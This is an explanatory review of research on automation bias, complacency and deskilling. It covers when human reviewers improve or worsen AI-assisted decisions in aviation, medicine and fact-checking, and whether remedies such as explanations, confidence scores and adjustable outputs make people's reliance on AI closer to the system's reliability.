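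People may also misjudge how well they did with a chatbot's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 3 points higher than a reference population that took the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. People who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. This is compatible with Horowitz and Kahn's finding, because someone can be good at deciding which advice to accept and still overestimate how well they did. People who wrongly believe that most of their answers are right have little reason to check them.

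## Why do supervisors miss errors when automation is very reliable?

Supervisors miss the errors of very reliable automation mainly because they have little reason to watch it closely when errors are rare and other tasks compete for their attention. A supervisor who has only been watching may also find it hard to take over when the machine fails. There is good experimental evidence for both problems, but the evidence that people lose their skills when they use AI is weaker because recent studies of doctors disagree.

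### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants that run largely by themselves. Designers automate what they know how to automate, which usually leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. The operator still has to handle the hard cases but no longer does the routine work that kept them in practice.

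Suppose an operator controls the temperature of a chemical reactor by hand. They learn how far to turn a valve and how long to wait for the effect. After a year of watching a computer do the job, their timing is off. When the computer fails, they turn the valve too far, then overcorrect, and the temperature swings up and down. They may not be able to tell whether the fault or their own mistakes are causing the swings. Handling a fault often requires unusual actions, so the operator needs to be especially skilled at a time when they are out of practice.

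Monitoring a computer's decisions is also difficult. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then expects the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. The computer may also weigh too many factors too quickly for anyone to follow. Bainbridge considers this kind of monitoring impossible and argues that operators can judge only whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable. That is enough in some jobs, because a result can be easier to check than to produce. For example, a driver can see that a car has stayed in its lane without knowing how the software steers it.

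Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Many supervisors of the time had once run their plants manually, and Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills.

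### Attention moves to other tasks

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people watch automation while they do other work. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. In the first experiment, they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system checked for engine malfunctions, and they had to step in when it missed one. The system's detection rate stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

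People noticed 82 percent of the system's misses when its reliability varied, but only 33 percent when its reliability was constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In the second experiment, participants only had to watch for malfunctions, and they noticed the misses easily whether or not reliability varied.

The participants could therefore spot the misses, but they attended to steering and fuel instead. The constant-reliability groups included people whose system performed poorly throughout, so high reliability cannot be the whole explanation. Supervisors may stop attending to a machine that always behaves the same way, even if it is not very good.

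### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias, which the European Union's AI Act mentions, can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine did not alert them. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment on both kinds of error, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. On a simulated flight, 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and told them the gauges were always right.

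The table gives the average number of correct responses. The 6.0 for students without the aid is their total minus the other two figures.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction from the aid | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions. The aid still raised the overall score, because it led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and only about 6 fewer on the 12 it missed or got wrong. But if mistakes on those 12 events did twice as much harm as mistakes on the others, the students would have been better off without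 the aid.

On average, the students thought the aid announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent, so blind trust doesn't explain these errors well. Those who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. The aid did not clearly free them to do other work better, since their steering was no more accurate and they found the session just as difficult.

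People can follow wrong advice even after looking at the evidence against it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied people supervising a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid named a cause, which participants could usually verify by opening two to four readings. In two earlier studies of this kind, 21 percent and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked everything they needed to.

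But Manzey and colleagues found that incomplete checking was only one cause of the error. Some people saw that a reading contradicted the aid and decided to believe the aid anyway. Others opened the right reading but did not take in what it showed. This last error is hard for an employer to detect, because the computer's log would show that the supervisor had checked.

### Rare errors are harder to spot

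If a machine is right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day will encounter an error every two days on average. If it is right 99.9 percent of the time, the same reviewer will encounter one every four working weeks.

The reviewer's own experience can therefore be misleading. After 500 cases, or two weeks of work, about 61 percent of reviewers of the 99.9 percent machine would have seen no errors, compared with fewer than 1 percent of reviewers of the 99 percent machine. Many reviewers of the better machine could reasonably conclude from what they have seen that it never fails.

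As with alarms, a reviewer's suspicions are less likely to be right when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer notices something odd that is ten times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The chance that the answer is wrong is about 9 percent if the machine is 99 percent accurate, but only about 1 percent if it is 99.9 percent accurate. A sensible reviewer therefore needs stronger evidence before challenging the more accurate machine, and will miss a larger share of its errors.

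Boredom makes the problem worse. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950, which found that even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. An automatic alarm can monitor for problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

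Fewer errors can get through with a more reliable machine even if its supervisor is less vigilant. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors made by a machine that is 99 percent accurate, but only 40 percent of those made by one that is 99.9 percent accurate. In 100,000 cases, the reviewer would miss 200 of the first machine's 1,000 errors and 60 of the second machine's 100. Whether the reviewer improves on the machine alone also depends on how many correct answers they change.

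### Losing track of the situation

Someone who controls a process by hand knows what it has been doing and what it is likely to do next. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness, and it takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. A supervisor who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time to do this.

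Automation can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. Suppose a car has a slow puncture that pulls it to the right, and the software steers left to keep it straight. A driver steering by hand would feel the pull getting stronger, but one who is only watching sees the car going straight until the software can no longer compensate. The driver must then take over a car that is already hard to control.

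A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments to test whether more automation makes people worse at taking over. A less automated system might only diagnose a fault, while a more automated one might also recommend a repair or carry it out. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the researchers ranked the results within each experiment and calculated how closely they followed the amount of automation. Scores range from 1, where every increase in automation went with better performance, to −1, where every increase went with worse performance.

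As automation increased, performance tended to improve on routine work (average score 0.51) but worsen when the automation broke down and people had to do the job themselves (−0.34). Situation awareness also tended to fall (−0.29). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Their method shows the direction of the effect but not its size, since a small but statistically significant drop in performance counts as much as a disastrous one.

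Performance after a breakdown seemed to suffer most when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The average score in that case was −0.90, though this figure appears to rest on only two experiments, both from the same Berlin research group. If the result holds more widely, it is a problem for arrangements in which a person is formally in the loop but only approves the machine's recommendations.

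### Do people lose skills they stop using?

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

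Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. Allowing for chance, the fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was also looking for growths. It is doubtful that the doctors had lost a skill through lack of practice, because each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If the problem was a lapse in attention, it might be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

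AI may not have caused the whole decline. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking for growths. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, or the patients or working conditions may have changed in ways the researchers did not measure.

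Two other studies did not find a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
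|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first and last periods, once the researchers accounted for differences between doctors and patients. But the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss of skill. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish estimate.

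In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues analysed 4,712 patients over three years at a Japanese hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI. Doctors' detection rates in the rooms without AI did not decline. In both this study and the Polish one, doctors alternated between working with and without AI, so neither shows what happens to people who stop practising altogether, which was Bainbridge's main concern.

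### Experience, training and a second person

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices. Complacency occurred when people had several tasks competing for their attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias, and that it affected teams as well as individuals.

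Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes one example, in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of an engine fire, then gave them a false fire warning. Under pressure, almost all of them shut down the engine, though they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

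Adding a second person may not help. In another experiment in Skitka's report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but one also had to solve multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors as the people working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no detectable difference either.

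Training can reduce automation bias even if it cannot prevent it. In their paper on the crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This difference makes sense, because an instruction on the screen gives a trained person something to check, while a missing alert gives them no cue. In the studies that Manzey and colleagues describe, people were also more likely to verify a diagnosis if they had seen the aid fail during training.

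Recent research has found similar effects in doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy. In an experiment with mammograms, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience much less accurate, though the least experienced were more likely to follow the AI. Sánchez rates the evidence of harm as preliminary because it comes from single studies or weak designs. Experimenters also often include far more wrong advice than a good system would give, so the results show how people respond to errors, but not how often those errors would harm patients.

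### When is it reasonable to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove a supervisor was complacent. Before calling anyone complacent, researchers must work out how much checking would be best. A supervisor with several tasks has to look away from each at times, and will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly.

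Checking every answer from a very reliable machine can take more time than it is worth. If each check takes five minutes and catches any error, finding one error takes about 8 hours at 99 percent accuracy and 83 hours at 99.9 percent. That much time is justified if the error could kill someone, but not if it would only misfile an invoice.

The objection is serious for the 1993 flight experiment, because participants may have had good reason to concentrate on steering and fuel. It is less convincing for people who open the right reading but fail to take it in, since they have already spent the time to check it. It also doesn't excuse the pilots, who by their own account should not have relied on the warning alone.

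"Complacency" can be a circular explanation. After an accident, an investigator may call the supervisor complacent because they missed the failure, then say they missed it because they were complacent. To avoid this, the investigator needs separate evidence, such as how often the supervisor looked at the instruments and what else they had to do at the time.

Less checking can work well when an organisation plans it and measures the results. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women that compared the standard reading of mammograms by two radiologists with AI-supported reading. AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, and 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The rate of cancers found between screenings did not exceed the rate under standard reading by more than the margin the researchers had set. The trial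 did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so it cannot show whether the extra detections saved lives.

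## Does a human reviewer make the outcome better?

A human reviewer improves the outcome only if they correct more of the machine's errors than they introduce. In experiments, people working with AI usually do better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Review is most useful when the person is better at the task than the machine, or when they see only the cases where the machine's confidence is lowest.

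### A simple test

Suppose a machine errs in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its correct answers. The errors that remain are those the reviewer failed to correct plus those they introduced:

errors after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review reduces errors if the reviewer corrects more answers than they spoil, so ed must be greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranging gives the condition:

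e / (1 − e) > f / d

A hypothetical reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly overrides 5 percent of its correct answers (f = 0.05). Then f/d is 0.1, and review helps only if the machine errs in more than about 9 percent of cases. The table shows this reviewer's effect on 10,000 cases.

| Machine's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Introduced | Errors after review |
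|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 9% | 900 | 450 | 455 | 905 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 495 | 545 |

If the machine errs in 1 percent of cases, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 5.5 percent, because there are now 99 correct answers they could wrongly override for every error they could correct. Review would lower the error rate only if the reviewer wrongly overrode fewer than about one correct answer in 200.

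In practice, *d* and *f* depend on how reliable the machine is. People check a very reliable machine less, which lowers *d* and probably *f* too, since someone who hardly looks rarely overrides anything. A reviewer who approves everything leaves accuracy unchanged but still draws a salary.

An employer can apply the test without knowing *e*, *d* or *f*. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects an error or introduces one, so review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. Finding out which ones were right is difficult. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

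### When one mistake is worse than another

Counting errors can give the wrong answer about whether review helps if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose software clears 10,000 prescriptions as safe, but 100 of them are dangerous. A pharmacist who reviews them catches half of the dangerous ones and needlessly delays 5 percent of the safe ones. With review, 50 dangerous prescriptions still get through and 495 safe ones are delayed, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 545. But if a dangerous prescription does 20 times as much harm as a needless delay, the total harm falls by about a quarter, from the equivalent of 2,000 delays to 1,495.

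The calculation can account for harm by multiplying f/d by the harm from a wrong override divided by the harm from an uncorrected error. Here that lowers the error rate below which review stops helping from about 9 percent to 0.5 percent.

Review can also be less worthwhile when a wrong override does more harm than an uncorrected error. Suppose an automatic brake sometimes stops a train for no reason, and the driver can override it. A needless stop delays the train by a few minutes, while overriding a necessary one could cause a crash. If a wrong override does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop, a driver with the same *d* and *f* helps only if more than two-thirds of the stops are needless.

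### What the experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone, and people did with the AI. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are relevant to human review.

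People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One of the studies in the review shows this reversal with the same AI accuracy in two tasks.

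| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI erred in 27 percent of cases in both tasks, so its error rate can't explain why people helped in one and not the other. In the bird task, errors fell from 27 to 10 percent, so people corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors. In the hotel task, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it.

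Comparing the combination with the better of the two is a demanding test. An employer may not know in advance whether the person or the machine is better, and when researchers pick the better one after seeing the results, luck tends to inflate its score. The combination's loss also came from decisions between fixed options, which made up about 85 percent of the results. When people created something, such as text or an image, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

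Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same pattern in a newer review of generative AI. They used AI agents to find, read and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. That loss is larger than the 0.23 in the first review, but the margins of error overlap, so the difference is not good evidence that the loss has grown.

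Only 171 of the newer review's 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone. Most research on generative AI therefore shows whether people do better with AI, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's performance alone. The researchers manually checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated analysis, so coding errors may remain.

The newer review also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Still, it suggests that asking a person to redo all of the AI's work may be a poor use of their time.

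### Sending people only the uncertain cases

A machine that is wrong in 10 percent of cases overall may be wrong in 1 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones. By the formula, a reviewer could then make outcomes worse on the easy cases and better on the hard ones. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested whether sending people only the hard cases works better than having them review everything.

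*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) used fact-checking, a task on which earlier research had found that people could lower an AI's accuracy. In the study, 233 people with an AI's advice were right 66 percent of the time, while the AI alone was right 70 percent.

In the first stage of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. For each statement, they saw an estimate from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80 percent of the statements with an estimate of 80 percent were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

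People were right 73.5 percent of the time. If they had always followed the AI's estimate, they would have been right 73.3 percent of the time. When the AI's estimate was 50 percent, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62 percent of the time. But when the estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have done better by following it.

At each of these cut-offs, the AI was wrong in roughly a third of the cases, and participants corrected as many answers as they spoiled. They were therefore about half as likely to spoil a correct answer as to correct a wrong one. For the imaginary reviewer in the first example, that ratio was only one tenth.

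People gave the AI's estimates too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in what they knew or had found themselves. Twenty-nine percent of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues found in a later analysis that people responded to the AI's estimate about as strongly as they should have, but far too strongly to their own information.

People also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100 percent chance of being true than when the estimate was 50 percent. This was sensible, and the researchers estimate that the reduced effort did little harm to accuracy. Disagreeing with the AI when it was sure was the larger mistake.

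In the second stage, 2,000 other people each judged 40 statements under five different arrangements. The table also includes the AI alone.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide after seeing one of three rough estimates | 72.5% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| AI decides when sure, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
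| AI decides when sure, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

The best arrangement let the AI decide when its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, and left the rest to people. It was more accurate than the AI alone, so people improved accuracy, but only on the uncertain cases. Showing them the AI's estimate for those cases made no significant difference. The arrangement also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting automated statements as zero seconds.

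If the law or public opinion requires a person to decide every case, the useful comparison is between the first two rows. Seeing the AI's estimate made people 3.4 percentage points more accurate, even though they used it badly.

The gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 points, and it depends on the AI's confidence being low when it is likely to be wrong. Nobody reviews the high-confidence cases, so errors among them always get through. The participants were members of the public checking an older model that could not search the web. Experts might add more, while a stronger model would have high confidence more often and leave fewer cases for people to review.

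### Three ways to use AI in medicine

Medical AI can work alone, help a doctor who makes the decision, or choose which cases doctors look at. Evidence for one of these uses is often weak evidence for the others.

Microsoft's diagnostic study, published in *Science* in October 2026, compared AI alone with doctors alone. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how the system simulates a panel of experts. It chooses questions about the patient's history, orders tests based on the answers, and updates its diagnosis as results arrive. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) sets out the test's original design, in which a separate language model held the case file and revealed only the information that the doctor or AI requested.

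Microsoft's AI diagnostic system was right on 83 percent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors were right on 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and doctors 47 percent.

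The differences are very large, but they do not show what would happen if a doctor reviewed the system's diagnoses. At 83 percent accuracy, a reviewer would help only if they were more than about five times as likely to fix a wrong diagnosis as to spoil a correct one. Doctors who solve 36 percent of such cases alone might struggle to do that, although recognising a bad diagnosis can be easier than finding a good one. The study also compared the system with individual doctors working on simulated cases, whereas a hospital would bring in specialists for a patient this puzzling. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

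In a smaller trial that Sánchez describes, doctors worked through written cases, some with access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Those with access scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. Access to a more accurate model was therefore not enough to improve the doctors' performance much, which fits the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was stronger.

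In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz found a similar problem among radiologists, who gave an AI's predictions too little weight. In some cases, hiding the prediction improved accuracy. The researchers attributed this to too little confidence in the AI, but in the later fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues blamed overconfidence. The remedy may therefore depend on who is reviewing. Radiologists can also rely on AI too much, as in the mammogram experiment described earlier, where wrong suggestions misled them.

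AI helps doctors more when its suggestions are easy to check, as in colonoscopy, where the doctor can immediately look at the spot the software marks. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients, compared with 40.4 percent without it, according to Sánchez. In another trial with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1 percent with AI and 20.3 percent without it. The AI cannot perform the examination by itself, so the relevant comparison is with doctors working alone.

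In the Swedish mammography trial described earlier, AI also determined how much human review each case received. The software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of the mammograms went to a single reader.

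The AI-supported readings were at least as accurate as the standard ones. Sánchez reports that screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without it; the rest appeared between screenings. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. This is strong evidence, because the researchers assigned women at random and followed them until their next screening. But at least one person read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that AI could do the job alone. It also does not show how much of the benefit came from choosing cases and how much came from marking suspicious areas.

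The extra cancers that screening found may not all have been dangerous. There were about 140 per 100,000 women, but only about 21 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, and that reduction could be due to chance. Some of the other extra cancers might have surfaced later, and some might never have made the woman ill. The trial did not measure how many were in each group.

AI can also choose cases for a second look after radiologists have read them. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, so its mistakes could not affect their readings. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than two readers alone.

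Which errors a human reviewer can catch depends on which cases they see. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. At those rates, if it screened 1,000 people, 200 of whom had the disease, it would miss about 26 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 74 of the others. A specialist who examined only the people it flagged could correct the 74 false alarms but would not see the 26 missed patients.

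### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides average accuracy, such as noticing new kinds of failure, hearing appeals and stopping a system that has gone wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, in which case it makes sense to compare people using AI with people working alone. The defenders' reply is a good one, but none of the purposes they name requires a person to approve every decision.

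New failures are a serious concern because past accuracy does not reliably predict them. Suppose a faulty software update raises a machine's error rate from 1 percent to 40 percent. An inspector who checks 50 random cases a day and spots half of the errors would find about one every four days before the update and about ten on the first day after it. The inspector can report the problem without overriding any decisions, so routine checks need not introduce errors into the machine's decisions.

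People who work with a system can still fail to notice that it performs poorly. Sánchez describes a hospital system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did poorly when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the right patient only 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Staff had not detected the problem in routine use. A doctor who sees one patient at a time may attribute each wrong prediction to chance, while a researcher can find the pattern by comparing thousands of predictions with outcomes.

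Appeals can improve accuracy by directing human attention to the decisions that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 benefit claims and wrongly refuses 100 people. Eighty of them appeal, and so do 495 people whose claims it decided correctly. The machine is wrong in about 14 percent of the appealed cases, above the 9 percent at which the imaginary reviewer starts to help. That reviewer would correct 40 wrong decisions and wrongly reverse about 25 correct ones, reducing total errors from 100 to 85. If the same person reviewed all 10,000 claims, errors would rise to 545.

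An appeal can also bring out facts the machine never had, such as a medical letter that arrived late. Some people value a hearing even if they lose. But appeals don't help people who don't know they can appeal, and people who wrongly receive money have no reason to file one.

Deciding whether to stop a whole system requires different information from reviewing a single case. Someone who can suspend a fleet of driverless taxis needs crash reports, the authority to act on them and another way to get passengers home, but does not need to approve each turn. Suspending the fleet could lead to more crashes if the taxis are safer than human drivers, because passengers may go back to those drivers. A sensible rule for stopping therefore has to account for both the suspected fault and the risks of what people will use in the meantime.

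## What brings people's reliance closer to a system's reliability?

No remedy reliably makes people follow an AI's correct advice more and its wrong advice less. Making people think before they accept advice helps them catch errors, but it also seems to make them benefit less from good advice. Explanations tend to make people follow advice more, whether it is right or wrong. Signals that differ between right and wrong answers, such as "I'm not sure" when an answer is uncertain, are more promising, but several leading AI models often guess instead of expressing uncertainty.

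### Why more trust is not enough

A change that raises trust can make people worse at spotting errors, even if their overall accuracy improves. Suppose a program gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right. The table shows how people might respond to two new screen designs.

| Screen | Correct advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
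| Original | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Looks more impressive | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Makes errors easier to see | 68 | 4 | 72 | 84 |

The impressive screen leads to four more right decisions only because the program is usually right. On harder questions, where the program gets 40 of 100 right, the same habits would cut right decisions from 60 to 42. The other screen leads to 14 more right decisions but hardly changes how often people agree with the program, so a researcher who measured only trust or agreement would pick the impressive screen.

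This problem affects earlier research on explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions. The AI in those studies was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their scores.

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, kept 96 of more than 1,000 papers, excluding studies that measured trust without comparing it with what the system could do. None of the 96 tested a remedy in the field, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts. The remedies' effects are therefore much less certain in real jobs than in experiments.

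### Telling people why a system errs

Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, asked people to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. People who saw the aid make mistakes distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when they were unwarranted.

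This remedy can therefore reduce disuse at the risk of more misuse. Knowing a general reason for a system's errors helps people reject wrong advice only if they can tell when that reason applies. For example, people who know that shadows confuse a detector can check a picture for shadows, but they can't check for "unusual conditions" without knowing what those are.

Telling people how often a system is right can bring their average reliance to a sensible level, but it has a similar limit, because an overall figure does not show which answers are wrong. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Wang and colleagues with an aid for identifying targets in combat. People who knew the aid's reliability relied on it more than people who did not.

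### Letting people adjust the output

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its forecasts a little. In one experiment in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked participants to predict students' test scores. About a third chose to use a statistical model if they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In another experiment, participants were almost as likely to choose the model when they could move each forecast by only 2 percentiles as when they could move it by 10.

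Participants who could adjust the model's forecasts also made better forecasts, because more of them used the model and it was more accurate than they were. Small adjustments can't reduce accuracy much. Even if someone always moved the forecast in the wrong direction, adjustments of up to 2 percentiles would add at most 2 percentiles to the average error.

But the same limit prevents people from correcting a serious mistake. If the model is wrong by 30 percentiles, the best possible adjustment still leaves an error of 28. The remedy therefore reduces disuse but does almost nothing about misuse. It also doesn't suit yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a prisoner, because people can't adjust them slightly.

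### Showing confidence and giving explanations

An AI's confidence score can change from one answer to the next, so it could help people decide which advice to follow. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that people matched their trust to the AI's confidence, but their decisions did not become more accurate, perhaps because they knew too little that the AI did not. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers instead gave too little weight to well-calibrated estimates.

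Bansal and colleagues tested whether showing people an AI's explanation has any benefit over showing only its confidence. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer reviews were positive, do the same for book reviews, or answer logic questions from law school admission tests. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that blindly following it would not be the best strategy. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

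On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88 percent. Explanations made no significant difference in the other tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

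The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people did slightly better with the explanation than without it. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed that the explanation made no sense.

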